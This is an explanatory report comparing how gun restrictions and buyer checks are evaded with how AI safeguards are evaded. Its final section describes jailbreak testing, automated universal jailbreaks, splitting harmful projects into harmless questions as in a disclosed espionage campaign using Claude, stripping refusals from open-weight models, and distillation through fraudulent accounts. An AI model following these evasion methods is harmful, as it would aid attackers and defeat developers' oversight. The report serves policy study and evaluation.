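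Magazines made before the ban undermined the federal magazine limit more than any redesign did. Industry sources estimated that Americans had at least 25 million large-capacity magazines by 1995, and importers brought in another 4.7 million pre-ban magazines by 2000. All were legal to own and sell. A buyer in 1999 could still get a 15-round magazine, possibly at a higher price.

A new federal ban with the same exemption would start from a much larger stock. The Trace and Rolling Stone's *Docs Show How Gun Manufacturers Swamped the Market With Large-Capacity Magazines* reports that output of these magazines peaked at 37.4 million in 2018. That is more than the whole country was thought to have in 1995. Guns also last for decades, and RAND's *How Gun Policies Affect Gun Industry Outcomes* cites an estimate that Americans bought another 15.4 million guns in 2024.

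A government can reduce the number of guns in circulation by buying them back. Australia banned many rapid-fire long guns in 1996 and bought back about 650,000 firearms. Lundberg credits buybacks in Australia and elsewhere with substantially reducing gun deaths. But gun deaths in Australia were already falling, and researchers disagree about how much the buyback contributed to the decline.

People can also evade a state ban by buying the gun in another state. In 2019 a gunman killed three people in Gilroy, California, with a rifle that the state had banned. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank that supports stricter gun laws, the rifle came from neighbouring Nevada, where it was legal.

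### Redesigned rifles

Manufacturers could easily get around the two-feature test in the 1994 law. A rifle with a detachable magazine, a pistol grip and a flash suppressor was illegal. The same rifle without the flash suppressor had only one listed feature, so it was legal to sell. Colt and other companies quickly produced such versions. Intratec, whose TEC-9 pistol Congress had banned by name, brought out a modified model called the AB-10, short for "after ban".

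Enforcement could not stop these companies because they were obeying the law. Some states then banned rifles with a detachable magazine and even one listed feature, so manufacturers made rifles with none. In California, gun makers also fitted a lock called a "bullet button", which made it necessary to use a tool to remove the magazine. The magazine no longer counted as detachable, so the rifle could keep its other features. California closed this loophole in 2016, after the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting used rifles originally sold with the device.

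Legislators rely on features because most modern pistols are semi-automatic, like the AR-15, and a ban on all semi-automatic guns would remove many of the country's most common handguns from sale. The listed features let legislators single out military-style rifles, but most of the features have little effect on how many people a shooter can hit.

A limit on magazine capacity is much harder to design around. It bans any magazine that holds more than ten rounds, whatever its shape or brand, and capacity is closely related to the harm the law is trying to reduce. Someone can still carry several small magazines, and the 2004 evaluation found that relatively few attacks involved more than ten shots. But a manufacturer cannot comply with the limit and still give the buyer the forbidden capability, as it could under the feature test.

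### Bump stocks

Definitions based on function can also fail if they describe a mechanism instead of its result. For example, the federal definition of a machine gun depends on whether a gun fires repeatedly "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock is an attachment that uses a semi-automatic rifle's recoil to make it fire almost as fast as a machine gun.

For about a decade, ATF told manufacturers that most bump stocks were legal. In October 2017 a gunman using rifles fitted with bump stocks fired more than 1,000 rounds into a concert crowd in Las Vegas, killing 58 people that night. In December 2018 ATF reversed its position and ordered owners to destroy the devices or hand them in.

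The Supreme Court struck down that rule 6–3 in *Garland v. Cargill* in June 2024. The majority reasoned that the trigger of a rifle with a bump stock resets and moves again for every shot, so each shot takes a separate function of the trigger. The dissenters replied that the shooter only has to pull the trigger once and keep pushing the rifle forward, and that an ordinary reader would call the result a machine gun.

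The case did not involve the constitutional right to bear arms, and Justice Samuel Alito wrote that Congress could ban bump stocks by changing the law. A limit on the rate of fire would cover bump stocks however they work. But a skilled shooter can fire an ordinary semi-automatic very fast, so legislators would have to decide how to test a gun.

### Ghost guns

A "ghost gun" is a firearm without a serial number, usually assembled at home from parts. Companies sold kits containing an unfinished frame or receiver, the main part that the law regulates. They argued that the unfinished part was not yet a firearm, so they could sell it without a serial number or a background check. They thus used a gap in the definition of a product to avoid vetting its buyers as well.

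Police sent about 1,600 ghost guns to ATF for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. ATF could rarely trace them to a buyer because they had no serial numbers. In 2022 the agency issued a rule that treated many kits and unfinished frames as firearms, so their sellers needed a licence and had to run background checks on buyers.

In *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, decided in March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2. The law covers weapons that someone can readily convert to fire, and the Court found that at least some kits clearly meet that test. The challengers had attacked the whole rule before ATF applied it to their products, so the Court did not have to decide how unfinished a part must be to escape it, and sellers may still look for that boundary.

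In both cases, ATF tried to extend an old statutory definition to a new product, and the outcome depended heavily on the wording. It succeeded when the definition covered what a product could readily become, but failed when the definition was based on the movement of a trigger.

### Conversion devices and machine guns

Conversion devices, often called "switches" or "auto sears", count as machine guns even when not attached to a gun, so there is no legal loophole. Criminals still get them by importing them illegally or 3D printing them at home. Police recovered 814 from 2012 to 2016 and 5,454 from 2017 to 2021, according to ATF. The increase is partly because police have become better at recognizing the devices, but few people doubt that use has grown too.

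Some legislators have therefore tried to restrict the guns that people convert. A California law passed in 2025 stops dealers from selling pistols that a common type of switch can easily convert. The law affects many buyers who would never own a switch, and it leaves millions of existing pistols in circulation.

Before the recent spread of conversion devices, machine gun control was widely considered the most successful American restriction on a type of gun. Murders with legally registered machine guns are extremely rare. Few civilians owned machine guns when registration began in 1934. Fewer than 200,000 remain in the legal civilian market, and they often sell for tens of thousands of dollars. By contrast, the AR-15 is an ordinary consumer product, and the 1994 ban did not require owners to register theirs.

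Machine gun law also exempted older weapons, but anyone buying one must submit fingerprints and a photograph, pass a background check, pay the $200 tax and wait for federal approval. The government has a record of each gun's legal owner, and the supply has been unable to grow since the 1986 cutoff. Under the 1994 ban, by contrast, someone could buy an exempted rifle from a private seller without any record.

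This success is therefore poor evidence for banning products alone. The law combines a limit on supply with close checks on owners, and high prices keep most people who could pass the checks from buying. Researchers cannot easily separate these effects, because the federal rules apply in every state and began before reliable crime data existed. The rise in conversion devices suggests that the controls worked partly because automatic weapons were hard to get illegally, and that this is changing.

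### The AR-15 cases before the Supreme Court

About a dozen states ban assault weapons, and the Supreme Court may soon stop them from banning the most popular ones. In June 2026 the Court agreed to hear challenges to bans in Connecticut and in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The question is whether the Constitution guarantees a right to possess AR-15s and similar semi-automatic rifles (Miller, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear challenge to Cook County assault weapons ban*). It does not mention magazines, so even a clear win for the challengers might leave magazine limits for a later case.

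The justices heard arguments on December 2, 2026. Jouvenal, Mark and Bowman (2026) report in *Supreme Court appears skeptical that bans on AR-15 rifles are constitutional* that the conservative majority seemed to be leaning against the bans. Many of its members struggled to see how an AR-15 differs from other guns, the same difficulty that led legislators to write lists of features. The local governments argue that they may ban the rifles as unusually dangerous, but that claim is harder to defend when the rifle fires no faster than legal ones and outsells all of them.

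Inquisitr's *Supreme Court appears divided over AR-15 bans* (2026) describes a more evenly split Court, with the outcome likely to depend on Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Barrett asked about strict regulation as an alternative to a ban. If the Court strikes down the bans but allows such regulation, states could still require AR-15 buyers to register their rifles and get official approval, much as federal law does for the remaining legal machine guns.

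## Do checks on firearm buyers work, and how are they evaded?

Laws that make people get a permit from the police before buying a gun probably reduce gun homicides, although the best evidence comes from only a few states. The evidence for background checks without a permit is more mixed, partly because many people ignore the laws that extend those checks to private sales. People who would fail a check often get a gun through someone who would pass, and some of the worst attackers have passed checks themselves.

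### Connecticut's permit law and the synthetic control method

In 1995 Connecticut began requiring people to apply to the police in person for a permit before buying a handgun, whether from a dealer or a private owner. The same law raised the minimum age for buying a handgun from 18 to 21 and required safety training, according to HuffPost's *Connecticut Gun Control Law Sharply Reduced Gun-Related Violence, Report Says*.

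Gun homicides fell in Connecticut over the next decade, but they also fell in most of the country, so comparing the state before and after the law can't separate the law's effect from the national trend. Comparing Connecticut with a single neighbour is not much better, because no other state is a close enough match.

The synthetic control method builds a better match out of several states. Researchers start with a donor pool of states that had no such law during the study period. An algorithm gives each of them a weight, usually between 0 and 1, so that all the weights add up to 1. It chooses the weights that make the mix resemble Connecticut as closely as possible before the law, both in its homicide rate and in features such as poverty and urbanisation. The weights then stay fixed, and the mix serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the law:

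Effect in a given year = Connecticut's actual rate − (weight of state A × rate in A + weight of state B × rate in B + …)

Suppose Connecticut had 5 gun homicides per 100,000 people before the law, while state A had 3 and state B had 7. An equal mix of A and B also has a rate of 5. If the mix's rate falls to 4 after the law and Connecticut's falls to 3, the estimated effect is a reduction of 1 per 100,000, or 25%. In a real study, the mix has to match Connecticut over many years before the law, since almost any state can be matched in a single year.

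To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, researchers repeat the calculation for each donor state as if it had passed the law. If Connecticut's gap is larger than nearly all of these placebo gaps, chance is a less likely explanation. With 39 donor states, the strongest possible result is that Connecticut ranks first out of 40, which would happen by chance 2.5% of the time.

The first such study, by researchers at Johns Hopkins University in 2015, estimated that the law had reduced gun homicides by 40% over ten years. Governing reports that this meant about 296 fewer deaths, and that the synthetic Connecticut combined Rhode Island, New Hampshire, Nevada, Maryland and California. A simpler comparison in the same study found a smaller reduction.

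When researchers extended the data to 2017, the estimate fell to 28%. Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues (2022) report both figures in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of 17 studies that used the method on gun laws. They also explain that the method attributes the whole gap to one law, so it works only if no other gun law changed during the study, an assumption that matters for Connecticut.

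In 1999, Connecticut also became the first state to let police seize guns from people they considered dangerous, and police used this power much more after the Virginia Tech shooting in 2007. One of the reviewed studies estimates that the seizure law reduced gun suicides by 14% in that later period. Some of the reduction that the longer study attributes to permits may therefore come from seizures. The 40% estimate ends before seizures increased, but it covers fewer years.

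### Missouri's repeal

Missouri made the opposite change in 2007, when it repealed a law that had required permits for handguns since 1921. In an early estimate reported in CBS 58's *Connecticut's strict gun law linked to large homicide drop*, Daniel Webster and his colleagues at Johns Hopkins found 23% more gun murders from 2007 to 2010 than in the years before the repeal.

McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues (2020), in *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide*, used synthetic control on data up to 2016 and found that the repeal was associated with 47% more gun homicides, twice the earlier estimate. But Missouri's non-gun homicides also rose, by 18%. A handgun law should have little effect on those, so something else was probably making the state more violent.

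If this general rise affected gun homicides equally, dividing 1.47 by 1.18 leaves an increase of about 25%, close to the original estimate. This correction is rough, since whatever drove the violence may have affected shootings more than stabbings, but 47% is probably too high an estimate of the repeal's effect alone.

Injuries show a similar pattern. Doucette, Meyerson and colleagues (2024), in *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*, estimated that Missouri's repeal increased hospital admissions for gunshot wounds by 36%. Missouri's actual rate rose much less, from 1.54 to 1.73 per 100,000 people. The estimate is larger because the synthetic Missouri's rate fell over the same years, to about 1.28. More than half of the estimated effect is therefore a decline that Missouri would supposedly have had if it had kept its permits.

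That part depends heavily on one state, because North Carolina made up 74% of the synthetic Missouri. If gun injuries fell in North Carolina for local reasons, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting gap between Missouri and synthetic Missouri to the repeal. Doucette and colleagues repeated the analysis, leaving out one donor state at a time, and considered the result robust.

They also studied Maryland, which began requiring handgun licences in 2013. Gunshot admissions were 32% lower than expected over the next three years. But the same law banned many assault weapons and limited magazines to ten rounds, so the estimate combines the effects of restricting products and checking buyers. The earlier evidence on rifle bans suggests that licensing accounted for more of the drop, but three years of data from one state are not enough to establish this.

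### Background checks without a permit

A state can check every buyer without issuing permits by requiring private sellers to complete their sales through a dealer or the police, who run a background check at the time of purchase. Researchers call this a universal or comprehensive background check. For years they often grouped it with permit laws because both require a check on every buyer.

To separate the effect of permits from that of checks, McCourt and colleagues compared the permit laws in Connecticut and Missouri with laws in Maryland and Pennsylvania that required a point-of-sale check for all handguns but no permit. The Maryland law they studied dates from the 1990s, well before the state introduced licences.

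| State and law | Gun homicides | Gun suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, permits from 1995 | 28% lower | 33% lower |
| Missouri, permits repealed in 2007 | 47% higher | 24% higher |
| Maryland, checks without permits from 1996 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Pennsylvania, checks without permits from the mid-1990s | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Maryland's gun homicide rate was 17.5% higher than expected, according to OrthoAtlanta's *Gun Licensing Laws Help Keep Murders, Suicides Down*. Background checks seem unlikely to cause murders, so it is more likely that the synthetic Maryland was a poor guide to the real one. That is a reason to be careful with the figures for Connecticut and Missouri too.

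Results in other states are similar. Degli Esposti and colleagues found no change in gun deaths after California adopted universal checks in 1991, or after Indiana and Tennessee repealed theirs in 1998.

These laws may have failed because people did not follow them. Requiring checks on private sales should increase the number of checks. The number rose in Delaware and Oregon, but not measurably in Washington or Colorado. Opponents of Washington's law held an "I will not comply" rally in the state capital, and many county law enforcement officials in Colorado said they would not enforce theirs. In states where checks did not measurably increase, a study of deaths measures the effect of passing the law more than the effect of checking buyers.

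*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) makes the broadest comparison, covering 48 states from 1976 to 2022. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in homicide in states that passed a law with the change elsewhere in the same years. Requiring permits for all guns was associated with 18.3% fewer gun homicides, while universal background checks without such permits were associated with a statistically insignificant increase of 3.7%. Permits had no clear association with non-gun homicides, which makes it less likely that a general fall in violence explains the result.

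The estimate for permits is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 1.9% to a 32% reduction. It is based on only seven states that introduced permits covering every gun. Those states already had lower homicide rates than other states, and in about half of them the trend before the law differed somewhat. Siegel counts Maryland and New York among the states with checks alone, because their licences cover handguns but not all firearms, so the study doesn't cleanly compare states that license handgun buyers with states that don't.

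*What Are the Most Effective Policies in Reducing Gun Homicides?* (Siegel and Boine, 2019) listed universal background checks among its three highest priorities for legislation. Siegel's later work supports them only in combination with permits.

### What a permit adds

A permit law sends buyers to the police before they can buy from anyone. The main differences from a dealer's background check are these:

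| | Dealer background check | Permit |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles it | The dealer, by phone or computer | State or local police |
| Proof of identity | An identity document shown to the dealer | Often fingerprints, and usually an appearance in person |
| Records searched | Mainly federal databases | Local, state and federal records |
| Time | Usually minutes | Often days or weeks |
| Private sales | Not covered by federal law | Covered, since the buyer needs the permit whoever is selling |

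Siegel explains that state databases are better at revealing restraining orders and lesser offences that bar someone from owning a gun, such as domestic violence misdemeanours. A permit also makes it easier for an honest private seller to comply, because the seller can ask to see it instead of arranging a check. A person who would lie to a shop assistant may be less willing to lie to a police officer while giving fingerprints.

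The delay gives police time to search older records. It may also stop someone from buying a gun during a crisis, even if the police never refuse anyone. This probably matters most for suicide.

No study has shown which of these features matters most. In 2012 Michigan dropped its permit requirement for purchases from dealers but kept it for private sales, and Doucette and colleagues found no significant change in gunshot admissions afterwards. That result fits the idea that permits work mainly by covering private sales, but with only four years of data the study could have missed a moderate effect.

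If permits keep guns from criminals, repealing them should change where criminals get their guns. Police can test this by sending recovered guns to ATF, which traces them to their first retail sale. While Missouri required permits, traffickers had a reason to buy in neighbouring states with weaker rules. After the state repealed the requirement, a larger share of the guns recovered from crimes in Missouri came from Missouri shops. A larger share was also recovered within a year of first sale, which investigators treat as a sign that the buyer meant to pass the gun on.

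The published estimates for 2008 to 2019 are increases of 5 percentage points in the share bought within the state and 10 points in the share recovered within a year. The first estimate lies outside its printed confidence interval of 8 to 13 points, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong. Both estimates are still increases, as the theory predicts, and a general rise in violence would not obviously produce them.

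Doucette and colleagues describe a survey of people with experience of Baltimore's illegal gun market, conducted after Maryland introduced licences. About 40% said it had become harder to find a gun. That suggests the law made guns harder to get for many buyers, although most did not report a change.

Permits can go out of date. RAND notes that some states exempt permit holders from further background checks for up to five years. A permit holder who commits a disqualifying crime during that time can keep using the permit to buy guns unless the state finds and revokes it.

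### RAND's ratings and the critics

RAND's 2026 review, which grades the strength of the evidence and not the size of an effect, ranks these laws in a surprising order. Napoletano reports the ratings:

| Law | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks by dealers | Fewer gun homicides | Moderate |
| Background checks on private sales | Fewer total homicides | Moderate |
| Permit-to-purchase laws | Fewer gun homicides and total homicides | Limited |
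| Permit-to-purchase laws | Fewer mass shootings | Limited |

Permits get a lower grade than private-sale checks, even though the studies that compare the two directly favour permits. One reason is that few states have changed their permit laws recently enough for researchers to study the change. Of the states that currently have permit laws, only Connecticut and Maryland adopted them in the 30 years before 2024.

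The grade for private-sale checks is harder to reconcile with the null results from Maryland, Pennsylvania and California. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) had already rated the evidence on these checks moderate. The difference may come partly from older research that grouped universal checks with permits, and partly from how well states enforced their laws. The grade is not evidence that a state could drop its permits and rely on point-of-sale checks.

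RAND has become more confident about permits over time. The Trace (2024) reported that RAND's previous edition had for the first time found limited evidence on mass shootings, and RAND says its 2026 edition increases confidence that permits may reduce homicides.

The gun industry's trade association, NSSF, disputes the Connecticut research. Its *Weak Bloomberg Study Draws Unfounded Conclusions* (2015) accuses the researchers of choosing years and variables that favoured the conclusion they wanted. In *CPRC* (2015), reposted by the Pennsylvania gun rights group FOAC, the Crime Prevention Research Center similarly calls the 40% figure cherry-picked.

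The choice of years mattered, since the estimate fell by nearly a third when the study period grew longer. But the effect did not disappear, and selective choice of years would not explain why the repeal of a similar law in Missouri was followed by the opposite change. The objection about numbers is stronger. All the synthetic control studies of permits that Degli Esposti and colleagues reviewed came from those two states. A small group of researchers wrote most of the 17 studies in the review, and one person was an author of seven. Independent teams could choose different donor states and get different results.

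States often pass several gun laws together, as Maryland did in 2013, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one law. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* warns against combining all of a state's laws into one score, because that hides how each law works. The repeals of permit laws in Iowa in 2021 and North Carolina in 2023 may help more, although the national surge in killings during the pandemic will make Iowa's repeal hard to study.

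### Private sales, straw purchases and theft

Most people who use a gun in a crime did not buy it from a dealer in their own name. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistics agency, surveyed American prisoners in 2016 and asked those who had possessed a gun during their offence where they got it. Their answers included:

| Source of the gun | Share of prisoners who had one |
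|---|---|
| The street or the underground market | 43% |
| Family, friends or a gift | 25% |
| Bought from a licensed dealer in their own name | 7% |
| Found at the scene of the crime | 7% |
| Stolen by the prisoner | 6% |

Fewer than 1% got the gun at a gun show, although gun shows receive a great deal of attention in debates about background checks.

These figures show where criminals get guns when they avoid the check, but not how many people the check stops. The survey would not include someone who failed to get a gun and so never committed an armed offence. It also does not show how many of the 7% had a disqualifying record when they bought the gun.

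The simplest way to avoid a background check is to buy from a private seller in a state that does not regulate private sales. Matthew Miller, Lisa Hepburn and Deborah Azrael surveyed gun owners in 2015 and found that 22% of those who had acquired a gun in the previous two years had done so without a check. For private purchases the figure was 50% overall, 57% in states that did not regulate such sales and 26% in states that did. The laws therefore seem to reduce purchases without checks, even though many people break them. However, the survey depended on owners' memories and honesty, and states with these laws may have had more cautious sellers to begin with.

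In a straw purchase, someone who can pass the check buys a gun for someone who can't or doesn't want to. Straw purchases are difficult to detect because the person at the counter does pass the check. ATF reviewed 1,530 of its trafficking investigations from 1996 to 1998 and found straw purchasers in almost half of them. Congress made straw purchasing a separate federal crime in 2022, with a sentence of up to 15 years, but a dealer still has to notice that a customer is buying for someone else.

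Permits make straw purchasing riskier, since the buyer has to deal with the police and leave a record. They can't prevent it entirely, because a girlfriend or cousin with a clean record can get a permit as easily as anyone else and may feel pressure to do so.

Theft gets around any check on buyers. ATF counted more than a million guns reported stolen from private owners between 2017 and 2021. Only 6% of the prisoners had stolen their gun themselves, but thieves also sell guns, so some of the guns others got on the street must have been stolen too. Safe storage laws address this route better than purchaser checks do.

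### False identities and late answers

Buyers can evade a background check by using a false identity. In 2001 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that undercover investigators had tried to buy guns in five states with counterfeit driving licences and succeeded every time. The dealers had followed the rules, but the system searched for records under invented names and found none. Fingerprints would have made this much harder, because they stay the same when a person uses a false name.

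That test is old, and modern licences are harder to forge. Someone can still borrow a real licence from a person who looks similar.

Federal law also lets a dealer complete a sale if the FBI has not given an answer after three business days. The Brady Act originally imposed a five-day wait for handguns, which expired in 1998 when the computerised system replaced it, according to The Journalist's Resource. Most checks now finish quickly, but some are delayed, often because someone needs to look up the buyer's arrest or court record. Buyers whose sales can go ahead under the three-day rule are therefore more likely than other buyers to be prohibited from having a gun.

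In April 2015 Dylann Roof tried to buy a pistol in South Carolina. He had admitted to possessing illegal drugs, which should have barred him from the purchase, but the FBI examiner could not find the police report in time. The dealer completed the sale after three days, as the law allowed, and in June Roof murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. In 2016 the FBI asked ATF more than 4,000 times to recover guns from prohibited buyers.

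A permit requirement reverses this default, because the buyer has no permit until the police approve one. Congress moved slightly in the same direction in 2022, when it gave the FBI up to ten business days to check buyers under 21 whose juvenile records need a closer look.

People who try to buy a gun illegally and fail rarely face punishment. Lying on the purchase form is a felony, yet federal auditors found that about 112,000 denials in the 2017 fiscal year had led to only 12 federal prosecutions by mid-2018. Many of those buyers may not have known they were prohibited, and prosecutors have more serious cases to pursue. But a person who fails a check can usually look for a private seller without much fear of arrest.

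### Attackers who pass the check

Even perfect enforcement would not stop a buyer with a clean record. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, funded a database of 172 people who carried out public mass shootings between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 77% had bought at least some of their guns legally, and 13% had made illegal purchases. School shooters were an exception, because most were too young to buy a gun. More than 80% took guns from family members.

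Many mass shooters can buy guns legally because they have no disqualifying record before the attack. A better database could help stop someone whose disqualifying record never reached the FBI, but not someone who has never been arrested and has told nobody about his plans.

Permits nevertheless seem to be associated with fewer of these attacks. The Rockefeller Institute reports that states with permit laws have fewer mass public shootings, and that shootings in states with magazine bans have fewer victims. Michael Siegel and colleagues found the same pattern in 2020 using data from 1976 to 2018. The odds of a mass public shooting in a given year were 60% lower in states with permit laws, and magazine bans were associated with 38% fewer deaths per shooting.

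A permit might deter such an attacker where a database search would not. Applying takes time and some planning, and the applicant has to meet the police, who in some states can refuse anyone they consider unsuitable. An attacker willing to prepare for months could still get a permit, and some did. The alternative explanation is that states with permits differ from other states in how many people own guns and why they own them. Most of these laws are decades old, so researchers have been able to compare few states before and after a change in the law.

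The results for permits and magazine limits may differ because the laws act at different points. A permit requirement may prevent an attack by keeping someone from getting a gun, but it doesn't protect anyone once an attacker has been approved. A magazine limit still applies to an attacker who bought every weapon legally.

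## How well do limits and checks on AI hold up against evasion?

By December 2025, British government testers had got past the safeguards of every AI system they had tried, though the best-defended ones took hours of expert work instead of minutes. The same kinds of safeguard do little to stop evasion on open-weight models. There is less evidence about checks on users, and most of it comes from ordinary accounts, which resellers created by the thousand, rather than from the stricter programs that vet security firms and laboratories.

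### How long experts need to break a safeguard

A universal jailbreak works on many kinds of harmful requests, so an attacker can rely on it for a whole project. The UK AI Security Institute looks for such jailbreaks by attacking models in partnership with their developers. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the answers its testers extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

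Those answers can help a novice. In another of the institute's studies, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those who had only the internet.

Safeguards against biological misuse have become much harder to break. UK AISI tested two leading models released six months apart. Its testers broke the older model's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than 7 hours and a new attack for the newer one. That is roughly a fortyfold increase, though it comes from a single pair of models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own staff did.

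Protection outside biology is much weaker. Davies describes a model that took testers about 5 hours to break when they asked for help with biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Protection also differs between companies, with some recent models taking about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours. Models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

Greater capability alone does not make models much more resistant to attack. In data from a public competition to attack AI models, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. Davies attributes the large gains in resistance to the money and effort that companies spent on classifiers and extra training for particular topics. If a company does not renew that effort, a more capable model may even be easier to attack than the last one, if it can do things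 that an older monitoring program fails to recognise.

Seven hours of expert work would not deter a determined group, but the workaround it produces may not last. The institute's testers report the flaws they find, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can then fix them for every user of a hosted model. But Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, and he thinks the problem is far from solved.

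In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can find jailbreaks, hours of expert time become a less useful measure of how hard an attack is. But an automated search would probably have to send many requests, giving the provider more chances to notice it.

### Why harmless questions are hard to stop

A more accurate filter does not help when an attacker splits a harmful project into everyday questions, because the filter would correctly classify each question as harmless.

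Suppose an attacker's project needs ten answers, and 1,000 honest people ask each question for every attacker who does. Refusing one of the questions might stop the attacker, but it would also turn away 1,000 other people. Looking for a user who asks all ten would be far more precise. But the developer would have to keep records and connect all ten questions to one person, and it cannot see questions that person asks another company's model.

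A developer therefore needs to know something about its users to enforce this kind of limit on its model. Even with good records, it has to recognise the project from its parts.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of research on AI and hacking, describes an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in late 2025, in which attackers used Claude to divide complex attacks into smaller tasks and to automate 80% to 90% of the operation. That figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how often its safeguards failed.

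Developers who filter training data face a similar problem. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may combine general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques and so help with a dangerous synthesis that no single training document described.

### Why safeguards come off downloaded models

Someone who runs a downloaded model controls the whole system, so they can leave out the classifiers and train the model not to refuse. UK AISI reports that basic techniques remove refusals cheaply.

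A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to fix flaws in the copies people have downloaded. When testers find a jailbreak in a hosted model, the company can fix it for every user, but a jailbreak that works on published weights will keep working on those copies.

Attackers may not even need to remove a model's safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that safeguards hardly hindered the institute's hacking tests on two leading open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro refused some tasks, but the testers still completed their work. NIST found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

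The gaps that data filtering leaves in what a model learns are harder to undo, but UK AISI concluded in October 2026 that further training may fill even these gaps in open-weight protein models.

Some hosted models have a milder version of the same weakness, because developers sometimes let customers retrain a model on their own data or use it without some of the classifiers. UK AISI warns that such access can create weaknesses that are hard to fix, so a developer who grants it depends more on choosing the right customers.

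### How far open models lag behind

A limit on a closed model matters most until people can download an open model with the same ability. Recent estimates put open models about three to seven months behind closed ones, depending on the ability and how it is measured.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a general index of ability and looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. It was still the best open model on December 3, when the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

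The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. The gap appears to be longer for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared Z.AI's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models, and UK AISI did the same for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro.

| Source | Ability | Period | Lag of the best open models |
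|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Through most of 2025, UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking between open and closed models. The gap has since narrowed on its tests, though its size depends on the kind of test. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on short, specific tasks. On long simulated attacks, where the model has to plan and carry out many steps, it only matched one from nearly seven months earlier.

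These figures may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions.

Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer withholds a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, comparing only released models understates the delay before the public can download something similar.

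An average lag also hides sudden jumps. UK AISI recorded some of its largest increases in hacking ability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match them. Three months later, Kimi K3 was still well behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 failed to run code of its own choosing for any of them, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20.

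However, an open model can be dangerous without catching up. K3 finished the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

Attackers who wait for newer models also pay less. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with older Anthropic models that performed similarly.

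These delays give software companies time to use the best closed models to repair flaws in their software before attackers have equally good open ones. They don't show how long a limit on biological knowledge would last, because UK AISI tested only hacking and cautions against applying its result to other abilities.

### Fraudulent accounts and copied models

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Companies often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can also use it to copy abilities that would be slow and expensive to develop. This matters for misuse because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, and its owner may publish the weights.

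In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts would have evaded its rule on who could be a customer as well as its terms of service.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says linked the accounts to the company |
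|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request data, computer infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |

TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded publicly or answered media requests by the time of publication. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and used the same announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic says in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms, which would make a mistake less likely.

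Much of the access came through resellers, who set up accounts and let others use them for a fee. They acted like straw purchasers, who buy guns for other people. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it, so the closures did not end the network's access.

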